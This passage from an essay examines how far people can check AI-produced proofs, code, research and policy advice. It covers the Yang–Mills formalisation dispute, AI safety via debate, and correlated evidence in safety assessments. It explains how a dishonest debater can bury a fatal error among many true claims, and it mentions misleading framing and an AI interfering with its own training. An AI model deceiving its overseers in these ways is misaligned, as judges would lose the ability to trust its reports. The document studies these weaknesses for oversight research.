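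Woit raised a different objection once the Lean code was public. Mathematicians can try to build the theory by approximating it on ever finer grids and in ever larger volumes. A compactness argument then shows that some sequence of these approximations converges, but it may show little about the limit or whether another sequence would have a different limit. Woit argues that OpenAI's proof uses this kind of argument, and that the official problem description excludes such proofs unless they also establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, a weak source, reports that the accompanying paper doesn't claim to prove that the infinite-volume limit is unique.

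The committee's statement doesn't address this objection. Arthur Jaffe, a member of the committee, wrote the official problem description with Edward Witten, and Mint quotes Witten calling the result a "very important milestone". That counts against dismissing the result, but it doesn't show that the proof meets the conditions in the description. The committee and Woit can agree that the formal theorem is true and still disagree about whether it is half of the prize problem.

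In *Asking the Right Question*, the computer scientist Brando Miranda (2026) proposes that Lean check the proof while a person checks the translation of the question into Lean, which he calls "dramatically cheaper than checking a proof". The Yang–Mills case partly supports his proposal, because nobody had to follow the written proof to know that the formal theorem was true. But it took specialists who already had a good idea of what Yang–Mills theory should be to see that the first version was too weak.

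### Correct and still not what anyone wanted

The same gap appears in code. Suppose a program must sort a list, and its specification says only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and one could prove that in Lean. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input easily fixes this. Test suites can have similar holes. But even a program that does exactly what its users need may be unwelcome to its maintainers, perhaps because it duplicates something they already have.

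Research findings can be true and oversold. A laboratory might accurately report that its new model gave fewer false answers than the old one on 200 questions, but title the report "A more honest model". Readers will probably then expect the model to be honest about other things too, such as whether it finished a task. The 200 answers are weak evidence for that, but a reviewer who checks the reported result against the data will find nothing wrong.

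Policy advice has these problems and some others. The table shows an invented memo about a tax on sugary drinks, sentence by sentence.

| Sentence in the memo | Is it true or false? |
|---|---|
| 1. Shops in the region sold 40 million litres of sugary drinks last year. | Yes, one or the other. Sales records can settle it. |
| 2. If the region introduces a 20% tax, sales will fall by at least 10% within two years. | Yes, one or the other, though nobody knows which when the official has to decide. |
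| 3. Sugary drinks are a major cause of childhood obesity in the region. | Only once someone says what counts as "major". |
| 4. The evidence for this is good. | It is a matter of degree. |
| 5. The health gains are worth the extra burden on poorer households. | It depends on how one values health and fairness. |
| 6. The region should introduce the tax. | It depends on the facts and on the same values. |

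Sentences 3, 4 and 5 lack a single right answer for different reasons, and what an overseer can do about it differs too.

Sentence 3 is vague. If sugary drinks account for a tenth of cases, some readers will call that major and others won't, even if they agree on all the facts. An overseer can remove the vagueness by setting a threshold, such as a fifth of cases. The sentence is then either true or false, but the threshold may not match what the official had in mind. The Yang–Mills committee faced the same problem with "exists".

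Quality comes in degrees. The evidence in sentence 4 might be one small survey, ten good trials or anything in between. An overseer who wants to pass or fail a memo has to choose a cut-off, and the false acceptance rate will depend on that choice. The cut-off in *QEDBENCH* roughly separated proofs that establish the theorem from proofs that don't, but there is no similar dividing line between good and poor evidence. There can still be a right answer about which of two bodies of evidence is better, so comparing memos may work even where grading them pass or fail doesn't.

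Two officials could read the memo correctly, agree on every fact and definition, and still answer sentence 5 differently, because one cares more about health and the other more about what poorer households pay. Some philosophers hold that value judgements, like factual claims, are true or false. Even if they are right, there is no agreed way to establish which ones are true, so an overseer can't count either official's answer as an error.

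### Splitting the memo into claims

One reply is that this only shows that people write memos badly. If the writer breaks the work into precise claims, a checker can verify them one by one. Miranda goes further than most and argues that a rich enough formal language could express most of what people care about, including love. Oversight would then largely consist of asking the right question.

Splitting the memo into separate claims would help, because a checker would then compare the 40 million litres with the sales records and catch an invented figure. Even the value judgement can be made testable. Sentence 5 could say that the tax passes a cost–benefit test if the region values a healthy year of life above a stated sum. That claim is true or false, given the forecasts and a method for adding up costs. The official still has to choose the sum, but a memo that leaves this choice open is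 arguably better than one based on an unstated sum.

The problems missed by checking the memo claim by claim are mostly omissions. Suppose that half the region's residents live a few minutes from a border and could buy their drinks on the other side, but the memo doesn't mention this. Each of its factual claims might still be true, if sentence 2 refers only to sales inside the region, but the tax might do little for anyone's health. One could add the claim that the memo omits nothing that would change the decision, but to check it a reviewer would have to think through the whole decision, which splitting the memo was supposed to avoid. Formalising the memo would have the same limit. It could guarantee that the conclusion follows from the stated premises, but not that those were the right premises to start from.

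A rubric, or marking scheme, can cover some of this, for example by giving points for considering how shoppers might avoid the tax. But somebody has to decide how much each criterion is worth. Suppose a rubric scores two policies from 0 to 10 on health and on fairness to poorer households. The tax gets 8 for health and 3 for fairness, and clearer labels on bottles get 4 and 7. If health has 70% of the weight, the tax wins by 6.5 points to 4.9. If fairness has 70%, the labels win by 6.1 to 4.5. Two graders who use the same rubric will agree, but only because whoever wrote it has already decided how much health matters relative to fairness.

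The grader also has to apply the rubric. *QEDBENCH* gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second rubric that penalised proofs for using advanced theorems without deriving them. The correlation between its scores and the experts' fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. This is an imperfect test, since the experts hadn't graded by the stricter rubric. But the AI judges' average scores fell only slightly under it, which suggests that adding a criterion doesn't ensure that a grader enforces it.

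"This memo meets the rubric" is a fairly precise claim, and researchers can measure how often a grader misjudges it. It is a proxy for "this is good advice", much as OpenAI's first formal theorem was a proxy for the existence of Yang–Mills theory. The committee could strengthen that theorem because its members broadly agreed on what they were looking for, but people who disagree about the tax may want the rubric changed in opposite directions.

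Some mistakes don't depend on the weights. A third policy that scored 3 for health and 2 for fairness would score below both the tax and the labels under any weighting. If a persuasive memo led a reviewer to recommend it anyway, an official who cares mostly about health and one who cares mostly about fairness would both call that a mistake. Researchers could count such cases as false acceptances in an experiment without first settling whose values are right.

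## Can the fault in a bad argument be found in one step?

A wrong proof has a first wrong step, which someone checking the lines in order will eventually reach. If a proof starts from true premises and every step follows from earlier ones, its conclusion must be true, so an attempted proof of a false statement must contain a false premise or a step that doesn't follow. A bad proof of a true statement must also contain such an error, because otherwise it would be a good proof.

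Even an omission shows up in a particular step. Suppose someone tries to prove that every whole number has some property but covers only the even numbers. Each line about even numbers may be correct, but the last line, that every whole number has the property, doesn't follow.

A critic can show that a proof fails by identifying one bad step, and a judge can confirm the criticism by checking only that step. Step-by-step grading relies on this, and so does debate, one of the main proposals for overseeing AI systems whose work people can't check unaided.

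### How debate uses the bad step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Each system answers a question, and the two then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and the researchers say only experiments can establish whether it is.

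They imagine a debate about a proof that runs to thousands of pages, in mathematics the judge has never seen. One debater, Alice, claims the first mistake is a particular lemma on page 1,729. The other, Bob, replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. The debaters continue until they have narrowed their disagreement to a single inference that the judge can check. Alice can't keep switching to new complaints, because she committed at the start to where the *first* mistake is.

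The search for the fault can be short even if the proof is very long. The debaters split the proof in two, settle which half they disagree about, then split that half in the same way. Twenty rounds reduce a million steps to one, since $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about the last stage, in which someone has to judge an inference full of words they don't understand.

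### A wrong step that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a more basic problem, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. They had people debate physics questions in front of judges who reasoned well but found physics hard. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the honest debater couldn't find.

For example, a quick test shows that the number RSA-2048 isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater can argue that it is prime by making two claims, that it has no factor below some number *X* and that it has none above *X*. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but would have to factor the number to say which.

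Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would fool a judge, because the honest argument looks so much simpler. They also give a general recipe. To defend a false claim *F*, pick a statement *A* that has an even chance of being true, and argue:

1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Together these two claims imply *F*. Since *F* is false, exactly one of them is wrong. It is the first if *A* is false and the second if *A* is true. The debater can defend each claim with another such pair, which gives four claims, then eight. Ten rounds produce 1,024 claims, of which one is false. A judge who checks 100 of them at random has less than a 10% chance of finding the false one.

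Honest arguments can be long too, so the judge can't distrust an argument just for its length. In the honest physics arguments published by Barnes and Christiano, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side. Almost every claim in an obfuscated argument is right, which makes it hard to distinguish from an honest argument, where every claim the judge checks is right. If the other side says there must be a mistake somewhere, the judge can't tell whether it is being honest.

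So a bad step helps a critic only if the critic can find it. This matters less for a three-page proof, which a grader can read in full, than for something like the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof. In mathematics, a critic could also avoid the search by having Lean check all 1,024 claims. Nobody has a program that does the same for a physics explanation in ordinary language, let alone a policy memo.

### Estimating where the fault might be

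Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, argues for an answer, and the other, the estimator, only gives probabilities:

1. The estimator states how likely the prover's claim is to be true.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
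4. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, and states whether it is too high or too low.
5. The prover splits that subclaim in turn, and the process repeats until a person can judge what is left.

The prover earns points if the estimator's probabilities are inconsistent between rounds, or wrong according to the person at the end, but only if the prover predicted the direction of the error.

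Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator can answer that exactly one is false and that each has a 10% chance of being false. That is enough to reject the original claim, which requires all ten to be true. The prover then has little to attack, because whichever subclaim it picks is probably true, and the estimator's 90% probability for that subclaim is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw among ten parts again, the error shrinks to about one point.

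Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can earn a positive average reward, and that a suitable estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low without using vastly more computing power. The guarantee for the honest prover assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim that might come up, that the person judges the last subclaims correctly, and that the argument is stable.

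Stability means that small doubts about the subclaims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then for some modest number $\rho$,

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion is wrong}]\le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

A proof that needs all 300 of its subclaims to hold is not stable in this sense. If no two errors ever occur together, the chance of at least one can be as high as $300\,\varepsilon$, so $\rho$ is 300. The claim that most published studies find a certain drug effective is more stable. If 200 of 300 studies find it effective, about 50 of those 200 would have to be overturned before the majority disappeared. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that $\rho$ is 4 here, and it stays at 4 for any number of studies as long as two thirds are positive.

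This kind of debate therefore works badly for mathematics, the standard example of an argument made of checkable steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future systems might use Lean for the mathematical parts of an argument and prover-estimator debate for the rest. If an honest prover can find only an unstable argument, that argument is rejected under the rules even though it is correct. This makes the method less useful, but it doesn't let false claims through.

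The paper also contains a good example of a local flaw. An earlier version had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. The last three of the paper's six authors found the error and fixed it by changing the definition.

There is little evidence yet on how the method works in practice. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a small model (about a billion parameters) to play both roles on reading-comprehension questions. They report that training failed to produce truthful reasoning. Instead, the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. They attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training teaches. That may be right, but it is hard to rule out that the model was too weak.

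### Faults that sit in no step

The drug example concerns what most *published* studies find. If the manufacturer never published its unsuccessful trials, every published study could be sound and the claim about the majority could be true, even if the drug doesn't work. Checking the studies one by one wouldn't reveal this. Unlike the forgotten odd numbers, the missing trials don't make any line of the argument invalid, because nobody claimed that every trial had been published.

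A critic may still be able to describe such an omission in a sentence. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters, Alice and Bob, recommend holiday destinations, and the judge is leaning towards Bali until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Nothing in the case for Bali is false, but the judge can check Alice's objection, and Bob can answer it by mentioning an express passport service. Debate has an advantage over step-by-step checking here, because an opponent can bring in facts that the original argument left out. However, the opponent has to know the missing fact, and the judge has to decide how much it matters.

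Selective framing is harder to answer in one sentence. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could make a series of correct claims that were misleading together. Their rules required the honest debater to dispute one claim, but none was false. They added a question to each round about which answer was better given everything both sides had claimed. This gave the honest debater something to dispute, but the judge then had to weigh the whole round, which is the kind of work debate was meant to reduce.

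A series of plausible steps can also add up to an implausible whole. Irving and colleagues noticed this problem in simulations that involve chance, where a dishonest debater could choose the random events so that each one looks normal. The same trick can work in policy forecasts. Suppose a memo predicts a region's tax revenue for ten years and assumes that each year will be among the luckiest third of years. No single year looks suspicious, but if the years are independent, the chance of ten such years in a row is about one in 59,000.

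Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater could summarise all the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. They note that this works perfectly when considerations combine in a way as simple as addition, but they are unsure whether it works otherwise.

### Ten good studies and one shared assumption

Bowkis and colleagues argue that evidence often combines in a more complicated way. They consider a laboratory that uses AI systems to study whether its next AI system is safe to deploy. In their example, the laboratory has ten papers, each with some evidence that the new system isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. If all ten rely on the same theory of how such systems behave, and that theory is wrong, they may all be misleading.

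Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose each study comes out positive with probability 0.8 if the system is safe and 0.4 if it isn't, and all ten come out positive. If the studies are independent, the results favour safety by

$$\frac{0.8^{10}}{0.4^{10}}=2^{10}=1{,}024\text{ to }1.$$

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that an assumption behind all ten studies is false. In that case each study has a 0.8 chance of a positive result whether the system is safe or not. Ten positives are just as likely as before if the system is safe, but much more likely than before if it is unsafe. They now favour safety by only

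$$\frac{0.8^{10}}{0.8\times 0.4^{10}+0.2\times 0.8^{10}}\approx 5\text{ to }1.$$

The first 0.8 in the denominator is the chance that the assumption holds. Someone who initially thought the system equally likely to be safe or unsafe should now put the chance that it is unsafe at about one in six. Treating the studies as independent would have put that chance at about one in a thousand.

No individual study contains an error. Each might even allow for the doubtful assumption in its own conclusion, in which case a positive result, taken alone, correctly favours safety by 0.8 to 0.48, or about 1.7 to 1. But a reader who multiplies ten of these figures together wrongly treats one shared doubt as ten separate ones, and gets about 165 to 1.

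Further studies of the same kind would hardly help. There is a 20% chance that the assumption is false, in which case positive results would be equally likely regardless of safety, so no number of them can favour safety by more than 5 to 1. Testing the assumption would help much more. If a test cut the chance that it is false to 2%, the original ten results would favour safety by about 48 to 1.

The table shows how the answer depends on that chance.

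| Chance that the shared assumption is false | One positive study favours safety by | Ten positive studies favour safety by |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 1% | 2 to 1 | 91 to 1 |
| 5% | 1.9 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 20% | 1.7 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 40% | 1.4 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |

Two reviewers who put this chance at 5% and 40% would barely disagree about any one study, but would reach very different conclusions from all ten together. Rereading the studies wouldn't resolve this disagreement if none of them tested the assumption.

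An unstated assumption in a proof is a flaw in a single step, because the step that uses it doesn't follow without it. A study that offers only *some* evidence doesn't claim that its conclusion strictly follows, so a missing assumption doesn't invalidate a step in the same way. A critic who knows about the assumption can still point it out, but the judge then has to estimate how likely it is to be false.

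Often nobody will know about a shared error. Bowkis and colleagues list several sources: AI researchers built from the same model, human reviewers with the same biases, and methods or concepts that a whole field takes for granted. The pattern of shared errors can also change suddenly. If a new system learned to interfere with its own training, all the papers that had ruled this out would be wrong at the same time. Picking a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would have to trust somebody, perhaps the AI system, to pick the right ones. Mapping which findings depend on which assumptions, as some safety engineers do, helps with the dependencies that people have noticed.

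Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing oversight methods, including debate, can't yet combine evidence of this kind reliably. Prover-estimator debate partly addresses this problem, because the estimator gives probabilities for combinations of subclaims and so can show that ten of them might fail together. But ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations and twenty have over a million, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the number of subclaims at each level is small. Their method also assumes a fixed rule for getting from the subclaims to the conclusion, but in the ten-study case the dispute is about how to get from the results to a conclusion about safety.

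### Judgement calls that can't be set aside

Even the clear-cut parts of open-ended work, such as code and calculations, contain many small judgement calls. According to Bowkis and colleagues, these affect larger questions, such as whether an experiment is valid and whether its errors are likely to match those of other experiments. This makes it harder to leave the clear-cut parts to programs and step-by-step graders while people concentrate on the few places that call for judgement.

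A laboratory might test a model's honesty with 200 questions, of which the model declines to answer 50 and answers 15 falsely. Its error rate is 10% if the laboratory leaves out the refusals and 7.5% if it counts them as honest answers. A reviewer could defend either choice. But the laboratory also chose the questions, decided which half-truths count as false, and selected the earlier model for comparison. If six such choices each make the model look 3% better, together they make it look about 19% better, even though a reviewer might not object to any of them.

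When many people make these choices independently, some of their biases will cancel, but if one AI system makes them all, in study after study, the biases may all point the same way. They would then be another hidden source of correlation. A reviewer can't check every choice and doesn't know in advance which ones matter.

This objection is strong against any plan that confines human attention to a list of "fuzzy" tasks, but weaker against checking work in parts. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting up a task is still useful as long as people can judge the parts better than the whole. The laboratory could also rerun its analysis with the other defensible choices and see whether it still finds the improvement. That would test the combined effect of the choices someone thought to vary, without anyone having to decide whether each was right.

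Graders of proofs also make judgement calls, such as whether a step needs more explanation. But they can ask for the explanation, and if the step is valid, the doubt disappears. Valid steps that look slightly too brief don't make a proof invalid, even if there are many of them.

### Local faults in code, research and policy

All of these faults can occur in each of the target domains. The table sorts invented examples by what a critic would have to do to show that the work is faulty.

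| Work | Point to one place in the work | Name something that is missing | Assess the work as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A loop stops one item too early | The project already has a function that does this | Many small shortcuts make the program hard to maintain |
| Research | A calculation uses the wrong column of data | The team ran twenty tests and reported the only positive one | Ten studies depend on the same doubtful assumption |
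| Policy advice | The memo gives an invented sales figure | Residents can buy untaxed drinks across the border | Every estimate is slightly favourable to the tax |

Code comes closest to mathematics, because a single wrong line can make a whole program fail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how a debate about an AI-written change might go. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the two sides trace the calculation until they disagree about one call to a library (a collection of ready-made code). The AI that wrote the change cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system uses a different version. The judge then only has to check which version is installed.

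Some faults in code appear only when two parts of a program run together. For example, one part may report distances in metres while another expects feet, though each works as its author intended. A critic can demonstrate the fault with a single failing test, even though there may be no single line that is wrong.

In research and policy advice, finding a local fault is often less decisive than it is in a proof. A wrong column of data may reverse a study's result or barely change it. If a memo arguing for a tax includes an invented sales figure, that is a good reason to distrust its author, but the case for the tax might survive without the figure. After confirming the fault, the judge still has to decide how much of the argument depended on it.

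## Will the error come to light, and soon enough?

Some wrong work will get past any reviewer. How much that matters depends on whether anyone can later show that the work is wrong, how long that takes, and what people do with the work in the meantime. Mathematicians can usually show that a faulty proof is wrong, but errors in proofs can still survive for years.

### Eleven years for an eight-page proof

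In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Every map has a region with at most five neighbours. Kempe removed such a region, coloured the rest of the map, and put the region back. If its neighbours used all four colours, he freed one by swapping two colours along a chain of connected regions, for instance turning the red ones green and the green ones red. A region with five neighbours can require two such swaps. Each works on its own, but the first may recolour regions that the second depends on. Percy Heawood noticed this in 1890 and produced a map of 25 regions on which the method fails.

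Kempe's error took 11 years to come to light, even though it was a local flaw in a short paper on a famous problem and a single map was enough to expose it. Peter Guthrie Tait published another flawed proof of the same theorem in 1880, and it stood until Julius Petersen refuted it in 1891. Neither mistake did much harm, because nothing important depended on colouring maps and the theorem turned out to be true.

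Sometimes a refutation exists for years before the people concerned believe it. The Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky described such a case in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014). In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that the main theorem of an almost decade-old paper by Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov couldn't be true. But Simpson couldn't say which step was wrong, so the mistake might have been his. Voevodsky went on believing the theorem until 2013. He concluded that mathematicians rarely check a difficult technical argument in detail if they trust its author, and became a leading advocate of formalisation.

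### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, written by an unreleased model, and withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. OpenAI revised another 14, repairing proofs and correcting statements. One of the withdrawn manuscripts has the date 18 September in its file name, so the error may have been there for nearly three weeks before anyone outside the company could look for it.

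Reports differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it discovered the problems in an internal audit, and Mint interprets Retraction Watch's account the same way. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) also credits OpenAI, but a later Infobae article says that Scientific American credited outside experts. These accounts could both be true if outside criticism prompted the audit, but that is a guess. Either way, the check that caught the error came after publication.

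About 42% of the main results, roughly 300, came with Lean proofs. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. It called the withdrawals and repairs normal for mathematics at this level. That may be right, but a count taken after four days includes only the errors found by then, and would have missed the error in Kempe's proof.

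The proofs without Lean versions are the larger worry. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of them to be correct or fixable, but expects some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Retraction Watch, Alex Townsend of Cornell also suspects that readers will find more errors, and thinks OpenAI should have released the manuscripts with Lean proofs first.

Checking the rest will be slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, Infobae reports. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even reading the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming.

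Many of the papers are also hard to read, which can delay a verdict even when a definite answer exists. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone straight in the bin. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he saw cited other people's work better than before. A commenter on *Slopocalypse*, a blog post by Woit, looked closely at one of the physics-related papers and found the proofs unclear enough to be suspicious, but not clearly wrong.

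If a specialist needs two weeks to referee one manuscript, the 420 or so without Lean proofs would take one person about 16 years. OpenAI's model used, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro for each result. Lee notes that refereeing a long technical paper can take years even in normal times, and mathematicians told Scientific American that understanding the whole release could take months or years. In late November Infobae still gave the same figures, three withdrawals and about 42% with Lean proofs, but it drew mostly on October reports.

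AI systems may shorten the wait. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* reports that within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills Lean code, other groups were using AI agents to derive readable explanations from it. But quick verdicts from AI also need checking. When Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's most prominent results, the response called it a "serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a complete expert audit. Experts would still have to read the paper to check that verdict.

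### How errors accumulate

Suppose an organisation accepts 100 AI outputs a week, and 10% of them are wrong. Ten new errors then come into use each week. If people find each error after four weeks, 40 undetected errors will be in use at any time. If detection takes two years, or 104 weeks, there will be 1,040. In general,

$$\text{undetected errors in use}=\text{new errors per week}\times\text{average weeks to detection}.$$

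This is an instance of Little's law, which also gives the average number of customers in a shop from how often they arrive and how long they stay. It holds once the process reaches a steady state, even if some errors take much longer to find than others. Halving the average delay therefore reduces the number of undetected errors as much as halving the error rate does.

A long delay also makes the reviewer look better. If every error took two years to find, the organisation would accept 1,040 wrong outputs before it learned of the first one. More realistically, some errors surface early and others late, so the table assumes that each undetected error has the same chance of being found each week. It shows what the organisation would know after its first year, when it has accepted 5,200 outputs, 520 of them wrong.

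| Average time to detection | Undetected errors in the long run | Errors found in the first year | Apparent error rate after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 40 | 480 | 9.2% |
| 6 months | 260 | 295 | 5.7% |
| 2 years | 1,040 | 111 | 2.1% |
| 4 years | 2,080 | 60 | 1.2% |

The true error rate is 10% in every row, but someone who judged reviewers by the errors discovered so far would rate those in the last row best.

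### Software vulnerabilities

Four years is a realistic figure for some errors in code. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2022) estimates how long security vulnerabilities in large open-source projects last before they are fixed. The average was about four years, ranging from about two for Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, to about seven for OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. The lifetimes roughly followed the pattern assumed in the table, in which more than a third of vulnerabilities outlast the average. If the average is four years, about 8% last at least ten.

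These figures leave out vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet. They also predate the recent AI systems that search code for vulnerabilities, which may have shortened the delays considerably.

Once somebody finds a vulnerability, there is usually little dispute about it. The Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, for example, let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory because the code didn't check whether a requested length was larger than the data supplied. Researchers could demonstrate it by sending a short message and looking at what came back. But the bug had been in released versions from 2012 to 2014, and users couldn't undo any leaks from that time.

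The person who finds a vulnerability may also have reasons to keep it secret. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 exploits, programs that take advantage of a vulnerability. On average, an exploit and the vulnerability behind it remained unknown to the public for 6.9 years after the initial discovery. An error can therefore be easy to establish and already known to someone while the people relying on the code don't know about it.

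### Research that doesn't replicate

In research, establishing an error often means repeating the study, and few people have the money or the incentive to do that. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the 97 that had originally found a statistically significant effect, only 35 found one again. About 89 should have if all the original effects had been real and as large as reported. The effects in the repeated studies were on average about half the original size.

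Later projects found similar problems elsewhere. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* and found a significant effect in the same direction for 13. In preclinical cancer research, Errington and colleagues (2021) planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers but completed only 50, from 23 papers. The papers didn't describe any of the 193 fully enough for the team to repeat it without asking the original researchers. Where the team could compare effects, the new ones were typically 85% smaller than the originals.

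These projects took years to produce an answer. Readers waited about seven years for the results on the psychology studies, which dated from 2008, and the cancer papers were about ten years old when the project finished. Most published studies are never checked this way.

A failed replication also doesn't settle a question the way Heawood's map did. Gilbert and colleagues (2016) objected that some of the psychology replications differed too much from the originals. One original study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while the replication asked Americans to imagine those of a honeymoon. Such differences are a fair reason not to count every failed replication as an error in the original study. But *Many Labs 5* (2020) reran ten of the disputed replications with protocols that experts had reviewed in advance, and the effects were hardly larger. Repeated attempts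 can resolve much of the doubt, but each one adds to the delay.

People use a study's findings before its errors come to light. A study published in May 2025 combined 51 earlier studies and concluded that ChatGPT greatly improves students' learning. By the time the journal retracted it over doubts about its reliability, it had more than 500 citations and nearly half a million readers, according to TechSpot's *Major ChatGPT education study retracted after flaws found*. Other researchers may have designed studies around the result, and schools may have bought software because of it.

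Not everybody stops using a finding once the problem is public. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) studied papers whose results had failed to replicate in large projects, and found that only 12% of later citations acknowledged the failure. Removing a paper can also be difficult. In *Assuring an accurate research record*, MIT declares that it has no confidence in the data behind a paper it had investigated. MIT understood that only the author could request a withdrawal from the preprint server. The author had not done so, and MIT had to ask the server to mark the paper as withdrawn. In the calculation above, an error should therefore count as "in use" until people stop relying on it, which may be long after somebody detects it.

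### Forecasts and policies that nobody tried

Some forecasts in policy advice can be scored, and the scores have been poor. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. On average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming recent trends would continue. Events they had called impossible happened about 15% of the time.

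When outcomes proved them wrong, many of the experts didn't accept that they had made a mistake. They said the event had almost happened or would still happen later, and sometimes they may have been right. Events that a forecaster gives a 90% chance should fail to happen one time in ten, so a single miss doesn't show that the forecast was bad. One needs many forecasts from the same source to judge how good they are.

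In later forecasting tournaments, Tetlock and his colleagues identified people who predicted much better than average. But most of the tournament questions were resolved within a year, so forecasters could get regular feedback. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner note that the accuracy of the experts in the earlier study had fallen towards chance for events about five years away. Much policy advice depends on events at least that distant.

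Many policy forecasts can't be scored. The invented memo on sugary drinks predicts that sales will fall by at least 10% *if* the region introduces a tax. If the official decides against the tax, nobody will observe what it would have done. The official might also be given an equally persuasive memo that wrongly advises against the tax, and accept it. The region would then lose the benefits of the tax, with no failed policy to draw attention to the mistake.

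If the region introduces the tax, people will see what happens to sales, but not what would have happened over the same period without it. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. If sales fall, for example, a cold summer could have reduced them anyway.

Researchers can partly get around this by comparing similar places. Philadelphia introduced a tax on sweetened drinks in January 2017, and Roberto and colleagues (2019) compared its sales with those in Baltimore, which had no such tax. Sales fell by about half at the Philadelphia chain shops they studied, but higher sales just outside the city offset about a quarter of that fall. The study is good evidence on both the tax and the cross-border shopping that a memo might omit. However, it appeared more than two years after the tax began, and it measured sales. Any effect on obesity or diabetes would take longer to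 show. The result also depends on Baltimore being a fair comparison, which a critic can dispute.

For an organisation that accepts policy memos, the calculation above therefore understates the problem. If half of its ten wrong memos each week advise against something, and nobody ever discovers those five errors, the undiscovered errors grow by 260 a year without limit. The organisation also can't estimate its reviewers' error rate from outcomes, because outcomes are missing mainly for memos that recommended doing nothing, rather than at random.

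### What a late verdict is good for

A verdict that comes too late to stop an error can still help measure how well a reviewer is doing. A laboratory could choose 200 accepted research reports at random and pay for a thorough replication of each. If 20 turned out to be wrong, it could estimate that between about 7% and 15% of all accepted reports were wrong. Random selection matters because errors that surface on their own tend to be the easiest to notice. Proof-grading experiments measure reviewers in the same way, but with a faster and more reliable second verdict.

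Late verdicts can also correct training labels. Suppose a laboratory trains a new version of its model every three months, using work that reviewers accepted. If a better verdict takes a month, the laboratory can remove most of the wrong labels before the next round. If it takes two years, eight rounds of training will have rewarded the same mistake, and the model may have learned to make it more often. The laboratory can then retrain on corrected data, but people will already have relied on the intermediate versions' work.

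Checking work late is of little use if someone has to make an irreversible decision first. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a laboratory using AI systems to automate AI safety research could end up with a convincing but far too optimistic safety assessment of its next system, even if the AI systems aren't trying to deceive anyone. The laboratory might then deploy a dangerous system before anyone had refuted the assessment. This is more likely if further studies share a hidden fault.

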